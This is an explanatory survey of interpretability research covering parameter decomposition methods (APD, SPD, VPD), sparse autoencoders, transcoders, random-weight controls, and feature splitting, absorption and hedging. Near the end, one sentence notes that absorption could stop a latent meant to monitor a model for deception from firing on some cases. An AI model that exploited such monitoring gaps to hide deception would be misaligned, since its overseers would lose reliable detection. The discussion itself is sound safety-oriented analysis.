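Even a layer with random weights makes ANDs readable. Hänni and colleagues prove this for a layer with normally distributed weights and zero biases. To read the AND of inputs a and b, we add the activations of the neurons where the two inputs' weights have the same sign and subtract the activations of those where the signs differ.

Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1. If only one input is on, whether a, b or an unrelated one, the average activation is 0.40 in both groups, so the readout is close to zero. If a and b are both on, their weights reinforce each other in the same-sign group and partly cancel in the other. The averages become 0.80 and 0.33, so the readout is positive, and rescaling makes it about 1. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out in a wide layer. For a fixed number of active inputs, the width needed for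 an error of ε grows only as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

So the AND of "French" and "about cooking" could be readable from a layer that never learned anything about the combination. The same goes for XOR, which is true when exactly one of two properties is present, because

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

If a linear readout can recover a, b and their AND, it can recover their XOR too. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this might explain Sam Marks's puzzling 2024 finding that probes could recover XORs of arbitrary properties from language models.

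The proof constructs its readout from the weights, and a probe trained on a limited number of examples might not find the same one. A useful control is therefore to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. But even if the probe does much better on the trained layer, later layers may not use the AND. To find out, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output.

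## Can a network's weights be split into separate roles?

In the two-neuron layer described earlier, detecting the pair ab takes both neurons, and each neuron also helps detect a second pair. Dividing each neuron's inputs separately would split the ab role in two. Parameter decomposition keeps the role whole by dividing all the weights of a layer or network at once into parts that can each span many neurons. Shi and colleagues list it as one of four families of methods for recovering features from trained networks.

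*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the source of the 50-neuron network in the previous section, sets three demands on the parts:

- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the network's original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each part involves as little computational machinery as possible.

### Three parts for two neurons

The incoming weights of the two neurons form a matrix with two rows and six columns:

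| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This matrix is the sum of three rank-one matrices. Each rank-one matrix is defined by two lists of numbers, u with one number for each neuron and v with one number for each input. Each entry is the neuron's number in u multiplied by the input's number in v.

| Part | u | v |
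|---|---|---|
| ab | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| cd | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| ef | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) |

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such a part as reading along v and writing along u. When a and b are on, the first part reads 2 and adds 2 to both neurons' weighted sums. The other parts read 0, so removing them changes nothing. Each pair needs exactly one part, and the layer's three roles can be separated even though it has only two neurons. Each part links one pair's input subset, which the list v picks out, to that pair's direction, which is the list u and overlaps with the directions of the other pairs.

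Other ways of splitting the matrix do worse. Leaving it whole gives one part, which is enough for any input but has rank two and plays all three roles. Splitting it by columns gives six rank-one parts, and every pair needs two of them. Splitting it by rows gives one rank-one part per neuron, and ab needs both. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break a matrix into rank-one parts, returns only two because the matrix has rank two, and one of them depends on all six inputs.

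### Learning the parts

Nobody knows a trained network's parts in advance, so Braun and colleagues look for them with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They start with a fixed number of candidate parts, each the size of the whole network, and train them to add up to the original weights. On each batch of inputs, they use gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output. They then run the network with only the most influential parts, train these parts to reproduce the original network's output, and penalise high rank in them.

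The first test of APD used the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. This network uses a column of its weight matrix only when the matching feature is active, so the five columns are the natural parts. APD found them with almost exactly the right directions, but about 11 per cent too short. In the 50-neuron network, it found one part for each of the 100 functions. Switching off half of the parts barely changed the output if the parts for the active inputs stayed on, but changed it a lot if they didn't. Some parts also partly handled a second function, and this happened more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

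Braun and colleagues also suggest redefining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular part of the weights. By this definition, a neuron such as 4e:55 would represent "cat or car" only if some part of the network's weights processed the two as one thing.

APD is impractical for larger networks because splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 full-size parts would take 280 billion numbers. The result also depends heavily on how many parts one allows to be active at once, and nobody knows the right number for a real network.

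Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts from the start. For a matrix of 3,072 by 768 weights, such a part takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A small network predicts each part's causal importance g on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). During training, SPD multiplies each part by a random number

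m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is between 0 and 1. A needed part stays fully on, while a removable one can take any strength. Training requires the output to stay the same and penalises high values of g, so a part should get a high value only if the network really needs it.

The random strengths matter because removing parts together can hide what each one does. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does. Random strengths also rule out a lookup table, in which each training input has its own part that produces the right output for that input alone, and a leftover part makes everything add up to the original weights. The table would need only one part per input, but we would learn nothing from it about how the network works. With random strengths, the other parts stay partly on and spoil the output. *Targeted Recovery of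 Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) therefore lists a fourth requirement, that one can remove the inactive parts in any combination.

SPD recovered the five columns with the right directions and nearly the right lengths. It also succeeded on a version of the toy model where APD failed, which has an extra layer that passes its two inputs on unchanged. SPD found seven parts in that model, five for the features and two for the extra layer. It also worked on a three-layer network related to the 50-neuron one, although the results on the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed.

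### A language model in 10,000 parts

The largest published test with detailed results is on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts, of which 9,972 were in use. On average, the model needed 205 of the parts in use, or 2.1 per cent, at each token. Their method, VPD, adds to SPD's random ablations an adversary that searches for the strengths of the supposedly removable parts that do the most damage.

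They measured how well the model predicts text with different parts left on, and how much of its original training compute would have been enough to reach the same loss.

| Parts left on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
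| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only about 2 per cent of its parts left on, the model still works, but only as well as it did after 12 per cent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Inserting one with 16 million entries into a single layer of GPT-4 reduced the model's performance to the level expected from 10 per cent of its training compute. The comparison favours VPD, but it assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well. The removable parts also seem to contribute to performance, since the loss in the table is lower when they are partly on than when they are off.

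The gap is larger under adversarial ablation. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablation strengths, the model's predictions had moved by 0.83 from the original, measured by KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. After 160 steps, they had moved by 25. On the usual version of this measure, guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would score at most 10.8, so ablating some combinations of "removable" parts ruins the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness isn't the right goal, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits the model hardly uses. They propose testing instead whether a decomposition survives the ablations people are likely to perform. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough, but they expect to achieve substantially more.

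How researchers explain a model's behaviour can depend completely on the test they use. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 parts of the model that predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >" when all the other parts are off. The same 14 fail to predict it when an adversary controls the other parts. In a linkpost on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team argues that this casts doubt on many of the small circuits found by other methods.

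Many parts nevertheless have recognisable roles, including one that responds to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Attention layers divide their work among several attention heads, which researchers usually study one at a time. However, most of VPD's parts for choosing where to attend span all the heads. One pair of parts makes the model attend to recent tokens, and removing their interaction destroys this behaviour across heads.

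VPD's parts can also be edited by hand. Several parts are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon. The team changed the direction one of them writes in, so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the team admits it picked a favourable case. In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, training a single part whose label mentioned only German worked better than training the parts the project had chosen before.

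It is not yet known whether this will work on larger models such as Llama-3-8B, which was used in the earlier experiments on entangled neurons and has about 120 times as many parameters. The team wrote in May 2026, in a post read aloud on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reduces the computation needed by recovering only the parts that a model uses on a chosen set of inputs. Braun and colleagues had also argued that dictionaries might not take less computation overall, because researchers would need them for every layer and would still have to work out the connections between them.

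### Is there only one way to split the weights?

Ideally, two methods that both satisfy the demands would find the same parts, but APD and SPD split the 50-neuron network differently. Both split its incoming weights into 100 parts, one for each function. In the outgoing weights, APD also found about 100 parts, but SPD found a single block of rank 50 that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because the number of active parts was badly chosen. But SPD's result also depends on a setting. When they raised the penalty on importance too far, the block split into roughly one part per function, as in APD. They had reason to reject this result because it reproduced the network's output less accurately. However, they had initially considered both results possible, so this was a weaker test than one where the correct parts were known.

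Parts that the network always uses together cause a more basic problem. The extra layer in the toy model, which passes on two numbers unchanged, can be written as one part for each number. But rotating both parts by 45 degrees gives two different parts that add up to the same layer. SPD handles this by grouping parts that are always active together and treating the group as the unit. That works for one block, but if a layer contains several circuits that are all active on every token, nothing in the data shows where one ends and the next begins. A commenter on the LessWrong linkpost for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that the method would have trouble separating them.

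In the two-neuron layer, a role can be ambiguous even when the network uses it only occasionally. Suppose a and b always occur together. We can replace the ab part with one that reads a twice and ignores b, and add a fourth part that reads b minus a. Both write along (1, 1), so the total weights are unchanged. The fourth part always reads 0, so each pair still needs only one part. But if a occurs alone, the new ab part by itself activates both neurons, while the original layer stays off. The demands don't distinguish between these splits unless the data sometimes contains a without b.

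Bushnaq and colleagues have evidence that the number of parts is fairly stable. They ran VPD on the language model with between half and four times the usual number of available parts, and each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the 9,972 above). With transcoders, which are wide, sparse substitutes for MLP layers, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available. The stable count is encouraging, but two runs could use the same number of parts and still divide the weights differently.

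### What counts as simple?

All three methods measure a part's simplicity mainly by its rank, which is convenient but doesn't always match the number of roles the part has. The incoming weights of one neuron always form a rank-one matrix, however many roles the neuron has. So in the two-neuron layer, a part made of neuron 1's weights is as simple by this measure as the ab part, although it serves both ab and cd. In practice, too, Bushnaq and colleagues found parts in some decompositions that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when they read a large positive value and the other when they read a large negative one.

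VPD therefore also penalises parts for being active often. If a part is fully needed at n positions in a batch, this penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). That expression is about 1,530 for one part needed at 200 positions, but about 1,330 in total for two parts needed at 100 positions each, so giving each role its own part lowers the penalty. Splitting a single general role into narrow pieces would also lower it. The requirement that the model work with any combination of inactive parts prevents this, but the language model's decomposition meets that requirement only to a limited extent.

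Rank also depends on the architecture. Braun and colleagues wanted the parts to reflect what the network has learned, regardless of its layout, but they point out that a computation spread over two layers can count as more complex than the same computation in one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues describe rank and frequency as stand-ins for simplicity and say they have no general measure of it.

A short list of weights can still take part in a complicated computation, because the parts interact inside neurons. In the two-neuron layer, the activations for ab and cd together aren't the sum of those for each pair alone, so we can't predict them by adding the two parts' separate effects. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to examine such interactions in the language model's MLP layers. Their early results suggest that the interactions are simpler than the worst case, but they call this evidence far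 from definitive.

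## What do sparse autoencoders find that single neurons do not show?

Most work on superposition has used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for units in a network's activations, whereas parameter decomposition looks for them in the weights. An SAE is a separate network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a learned dictionary of directions. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, a dictionary with more entries than neurons should contain units that are easier to understand than the neurons. Several groups have reported finding such units since 2023, but SAEs with partly random weights do surprisingly well on the same measures.

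### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each entry in the dictionary belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. For an activation vector x, latent i has the value

fᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where rᵢ is the direction the latent reads and bᵢ is its bias. The SAE then rebuilds x as

x̂ = c + f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … , with one term for each latent

where qᵢ is the direction in which latent i writes and c is another bias. The reading half of the SAE is its encoder and the writing half is its decoder. If every qᵢ has length one, the loss is

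|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages the use of many latents or large values.

L0 is the number of latents above zero on an input, usually averaged over many tokens. Gradient descent can't reduce L0 directly, because a tiny change in a latent's value rarely changes the count, so the loss penalises the sum of the values instead. Some newer designs fix L0 in advance. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, while a BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

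The three directions at 120 degrees from the toy models show the effect of the penalty. Suppose they are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and only the second feature is active, with value 1. A dictionary of the three feature directions can rebuild the activations with one latent at 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary of the two axes, with separate latents for positive and negative values, needs one latent at 0.5 and another at 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the feature directions because their penalty is lower.

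But training would also favour the feature directions for the orthogonal pair rotated by 45 degrees. If the features are usually active alone, the sparsity penalty is λ along their own directions and 1.41λ along the neuron axes. So even in a layer without superposition, an SAE can find units that are cleaner than the neurons. If the layer has superposition in the stronger sense, it should also have more clean units than neurons.

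### Replacing a layer with a wider one

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. To explain how a latent before an MLP layer affects a latent after it, we still have to go through all the layer's neurons and their nonlinearities. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the layer. It computes latents from the layer's input x in the same way as an SAE, but it learns to produce the layer's output:

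|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output. A transcoder is an MLP layer with many more hidden units than the original, but only a few of its units are active at a time.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), show that transcoders make connections between layers easy to calculate. A latent's direct contribution to a latent in a later layer is its value times the dot product of its writing direction and the later latent's reading direction. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

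To test how much such connections reveal, they tried to work out what latents in GPT-2 small responded to without looking at any text that activated them. For one latent, the connections led back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, and its top examples turned out to include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Transcoder latents also seem about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. The team examined 50 of each from Pythia-410M in random order, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. This comparison didn't include neurons.

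### The first dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual stream of two Pythia models. The smaller model, Pythia-70M, has a 512-dimensional residual stream, and their main comparison used dictionaries of 1,024 latents.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" scored latents using automated interpretability. GPT-4 read five text fragments that strongly activated a latent and wrote a description of what it responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's value on every token of ten other fragments, five that strongly activated it and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. A latent that responded to words beginning with W scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as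 "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

On average, the latents scored much higher than the stream's coordinates, random directions or the directions found by two standard decomposition methods. The advantage shrank in later layers. Independent component analysis, one of the two standard methods, did about as well by layer 4, and in the final layer the latents were hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later latents may be harder to describe from the input text because their role is to affect the output.

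The residual stream's coordinates scored no better than random directions, as in BERT, so outscoring them is little evidence that latents are better than neurons. The MLP layers provide a fairer test. Many latents there were easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score, which left fewer usable latents than neurons. These dictionaries therefore don't confirm the prediction that a layer has more clean units than neurons.

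Cunningham and colleagues also removed individual latents from the residual stream. One latent was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token, as in "let's". We would expect this if the model uses that latent's direction to complete contractions and possessives. But the SAEs missed much of what the model uses. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40.

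In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the activations of the 512 neurons in the MLP hidden layer of a one-layer transformer, so the latents and neurons belonged to the same space. Most latents had no neuron whose activity closely followed theirs. Some latents responded to clearly defined sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and for these they measured how much more likely such tokens were when the latent was active. They also calculated which next tokens each latent made more or less likely. In a deeper model, this calculation would miss effects that pass through later layers.

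Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they did not activate on any of 10 million sampled tokens.

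One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Another responded to mistakes in code. It was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

Templeton and colleagues tested the effects of these latents by steering, which means holding a latent at a chosen value while the model runs. The model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge latent was held at ten times its normal maximum. It produced an error message for correct code when the code-error latent was held at three times its maximum. When that latent was held at minus five times its maximum, the model responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the fault. They had interpreted the latents only from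 inputs that activated them, so correctly predicting the effects of steering on other inputs is evidence for their interpretations. But they didn't report steering single neurons for comparison, and steering with such extreme values doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on these directions.

They also measured the correlation between the activity of each latent in a random sample from the smallest dictionary and that of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the latents, the highest correlation was 0.3 or less. They then scored 100 random latents and 100 random neurons on how well Claude 3 Opus could predict their activations from descriptions it had written. The latents scored significantly higher on average.

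These results show that SAEs don't simply rediscover neurons, but the comparison isn't quite even. The stream in the middle of the model adds up the outputs of many MLP and attention layers, so a direction there could combine the outputs of several neurons that each have a clear role. The latents are also active much more rarely than typical neurons. Fewer than 300 of a million are active at a time, so an average latent is active on less than 0.03 per cent of tokens, and such a rarely active unit may be easier to describe whatever its direction. Cunningham and colleagues report that the use of thresholds, which gave their own latents a similar advantage, didn't explain those latents' higher scores.

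### What happens when parts of the SAE are random?

All three studies judged SAEs by indirect measures, because nobody knows the features of a trained language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They gave 3,200 features random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time.

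When every feature was equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the feature directions. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length one) above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK, one of these three, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. In a second dataset, some features were much more common than others, as they are in text. On this dataset, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other types 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the common ones. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

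This is a demanding test. For 3,200 features with 20 active, the compressed-sensing formula for sparse decoders gives a width of about 100 when all constants are set to 1, which matches the width of the data. A linear readout of any one feature would pick up interference about 0.45 times as large as the feature's own signal. But the activations contained enough information to find the directions, since TopK succeeded in the first dataset. The other SAEs found different directions that reconstructed the activations fairly well, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right ones.

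Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, with 73,728 latents in each dictionary. For comparison, they trained versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting point:

- Frozen decoder: the writing directions never change.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the writing directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
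- Frozen encoder: the reading directions never change, though the thresholds and the decoder still learn.

For the BatchTopK design with an L0 of 160, the average results over three training runs were as follows.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
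| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns give a linear probe's accuracy in detecting a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the latents most associated with it. Guessing would give 0.5. In the editing test, the team ran the model on a word such as "Paris" and replaced some of its latents, chosen by a learned mask, with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people in Paris speak French. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others alone.

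On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. These scores measure how accurately GPT-4o-mini can tell whether a passage activates a latent, given a description of that latent, whereas Cunningham and colleagues used a correlation. Half the test passages activate the latent, so guessing would again give 0.5.

Full training adds little on some of these measures. For example, a probe on a single latent does nearly as well when the writing directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. They conclude that good scores on the usual measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, and they present this as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs.

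The paper's summary makes the random versions look stronger than they are because it quotes the best one on each measure. The editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, while the probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen one. No single random version matches the trained SAE on every measure. An edit that did nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, since it would leave the other facts alone but fail to change the intended one, so the frozen decoder's editing score of 0.55 is poor.

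The soft-frozen decoder also isn't very random. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can move a latent a long way towards a real feature within this limit. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction, but a latent might be useful with a weaker match. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity from 0.6 to 0.31. The editing score fell to 0.68 and one-latent probing to 0.64, so most of the performance remained.

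A latent's interpretability score depends on when the latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder is therefore the wrong control for these scores, because both versions with restricted decoders had a fully trained encoder that could learn to respond to meaningful properties of the text. The relevant control is freezing the encoder, and only about 30 per cent of the latents in that version scored above 0.7. That is far fewer than we would expect from an SAE whose latents average 0.90, but still a lot for latents that read from random directions. As with the random directions in BERT, some of the meaning that people find in a unit comes from how the activations are arranged, regardless of which direction they choose.

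Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that SAEs yield interpretable latents even when the transformer has random weights. One likely reason is that the network still receives real text. Different words enter it as different vectors, and if some of those differences remain after the random layers, an SAE can learn a latent for a particular word. A description of that latent could be accurate even though the network has learned nothing. Shi and colleagues make the related point that a network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well.

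### Changing one name in a sentence

A more demanding test is whether a few latents are enough to control a computation that researchers already understand. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, ran this test on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". In the known circuit for this task, called indirect object identification, some attention heads detect the repeated name, and others then copy the name that appears only once.

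Makelov and colleagues first built a dictionary by hand. For each property of the sentence, such as "the repeated name is John", they averaged the activations over all sentences that had it and subtracted the overall average. This gave them one direction for each name in each role, plus one for each order in which the names can appear. To change a property, they subtracted one direction and added another. The model then made the same prediction more than 80 per cent of the time as when they replaced the whole activation vector with one from a sentence that had the new property. Directions are therefore good units for this task, whether or not SAEs can find them.

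They then trained SAEs on the same parts of the model. To edit an activation vector, they removed or added up to k latents, choosing those that brought it closest to the vector from the other sentence. This tests whether a few latents can control a property without anyone having to interpret them. With SAEs trained on sentences from the task, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names but had only limited success in changing the name that appears once. With SAEs trained on general web text, a noticeable effect often required editing 32 or more latents, and some edits removed nearly the whole reconstruction.

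As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs on the task sentences with their decoders frozen at random directions. These SAEs were much worse for controlling the model than fully trained ones. Together with the weak editing result for the frozen decoder in Gemma, this is good evidence that trained latents are more than a random set of describable directions.

SAEs trained on general text, the kind that researchers normally use, did no better than the frozen SAEs with random directions. The frozen SAEs had an advantage because they were trained on the task sentences, so their encoders could specialise. Makelov and colleagues also say they didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly. Still, an SAE trained on general text can miss directions that matter for a particular task.

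SAEs can miss features that a network uses, even when they are trained on the task being studied. In one attention head, the name that appears once and the name that is repeated affected the model's answer about equally, but the SAEs learned clear latents for the first name and few for the repeated one. The directions for the repeated name were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues weakened the directions for the other name, the SAEs began to find more latents for the repeated one. A network may therefore have a feature even if an SAE has no latent for it.

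### Latents and neurons on the same task

The steering and name experiments support the view that a network uses directions as units, but neither included neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues directly compared neurons with transcoder latents in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. They used 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", with different years, where a sensible second year must be later than the first. They ranked the layer's neurons, and separately its transcoder's latents, by how much their activity varied across the prompts. They then kept only the top few and set the rest to zero.

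A handful of transcoder latents recovered most of the original model's performance, while it took many more neurons to reach the same level. The three highest-ranked latents each responded to years in a certain range and raised the probability of the years that followed. The 24th latent raised the probability of all years about equally, and adding it made performance drop sharply. Without that latent, the transcoder kept its advantage over neurons.

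This is better evidence against neurons as units than an interpretability score, because it measures how the units affect the model's answer. But it comes from a single task, and the most variable neurons aren't necessarily the most useful. A transcoder also has many more units to choose from, and some of its latents may copy neurons, so its advantage doesn't mean that every neuron is a poor unit.

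The comparisons by Bricken and colleagues, and by Cunningham and colleagues in MLP layers, are also evidence for directions over neurons because they compare units of the same layer. Their interpretability scores are weaker evidence by themselves, since random reading directions, and perhaps even transformers with random weights, can yield latents that people can describe. A good description therefore shows only that sparse coding has produced a describable unit. The evidence for directions is strongest where latents also allow more precise control of the model than neurons or random directions do.

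None of these comparisons establishes that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions were as interpretable as larger ones. We would expect this if the features were orthogonal directions that don't line up with the axes, but a small dictionary could also have picked out some of a much larger set of overlapping features. Larger dictionaries reconstruct more of the activations, but adding random directions to a dictionary would have the same effect.

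The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had around 12 million live latents, surely far more than the model's residual stream has dimensions. If each latent matched a separate feature of the network, the features would have to overlap. But an SAE may split one feature into several latents, merge others, or learn a different set when retrained, so we can't count the network's features by counting latents.

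## Do features have a natural size?

A network might have one correct list of features even if nobody can count them by counting latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call the members of such a list canonical units. The list must be complete, no unit on it may break down into others, and no different list may do equally well. In practice, SAEs fail on all three counts, but some of these failures come from the SAE's training objective and would occur even in a network that had canonical units.

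### When one latent becomes several

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) became three in a larger dictionary. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE for Gemma-2-2B had one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase l and another for tokens that begin with an uppercase L. A network could well use both the broad property and the narrow ones.

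But an SAE can split features even if the network has no narrower ones. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. Suppose all six directions are at right angles. A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs a blue square with "blue" at 1 and "square" at 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with one latent for each of the nine combinations uses only "blue square" at 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty, so an SAE with room for nine latents will tend to learn the combinations.

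Shi and colleagues describe a starker example by Makelov and colleagues, who generated points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The extra latents may capture some of the variation within each cluster, but the result shows that adding latents can still lower the loss after each cluster has one. Makelov and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 small, a two-way property, the order of two names in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents. Each responded to a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

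### The latent that skips "short"

An SAE can also divide a feature unevenly. Chanin and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B name the first letters of words and trained linear probes to detect each letter from the model's activations. They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One latent in layer 3 appeared to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it activated on all such words and no others. But it did not activate on "short", even though the model can name that word's first letter.

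Another latent, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on this word as the main latent usually was on others, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S, while doing the same to any other latent had little effect. When the team removed the S component from its direction before setting it to zero, the effect was no longer significant. They call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

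The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. In their toy model, a general feature is active on 25 per cent of inputs, and a specific one on 5 per cent, always together with the general one. The two directions are orthogonal, and both features have the value 1 when active. If each feature has its own latent, the average penalty is (0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2)λ = 0.30λ. But the general latent can instead switch off whenever the specific feature is active, while the specific latent writes both directions at once with a value of 1.41. The reconstruction is still exact, and the average penalty falls to 0.27λ.

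Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models. The average rate rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary, reaching about 35 per cent. These figures cover only spelling and depend on thresholds that the team chose by inspecting examples. They probably miss cases in which several latents absorb a feature together. Even one case of absorption is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model with a latent for, say, deception. The latent could fail to activate on some kinds of deception even if its strongest examples were all correct.

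### Too few latents, or too few active

Smaller dictionaries are less prone to absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a latent mixes correlated features when the dictionary has too few latents to separate them.

Their simplest case has two orthogonal features and a single latent. Only feature 1 is active on 30 per cent of inputs, and both features are active on another 10 per cent. If the latent reads and writes along feature 1, it misses feature 2 whenever feature 2 is active, so the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the latent to (0.96, 0.29) reduces the error to 0.07, although the latent then reconstructs feature 1 slightly inaccurately every time. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the latent is active on the same inputs either way. If the features tend not to be active together, the latent gains a negative component along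 feature 2 instead.

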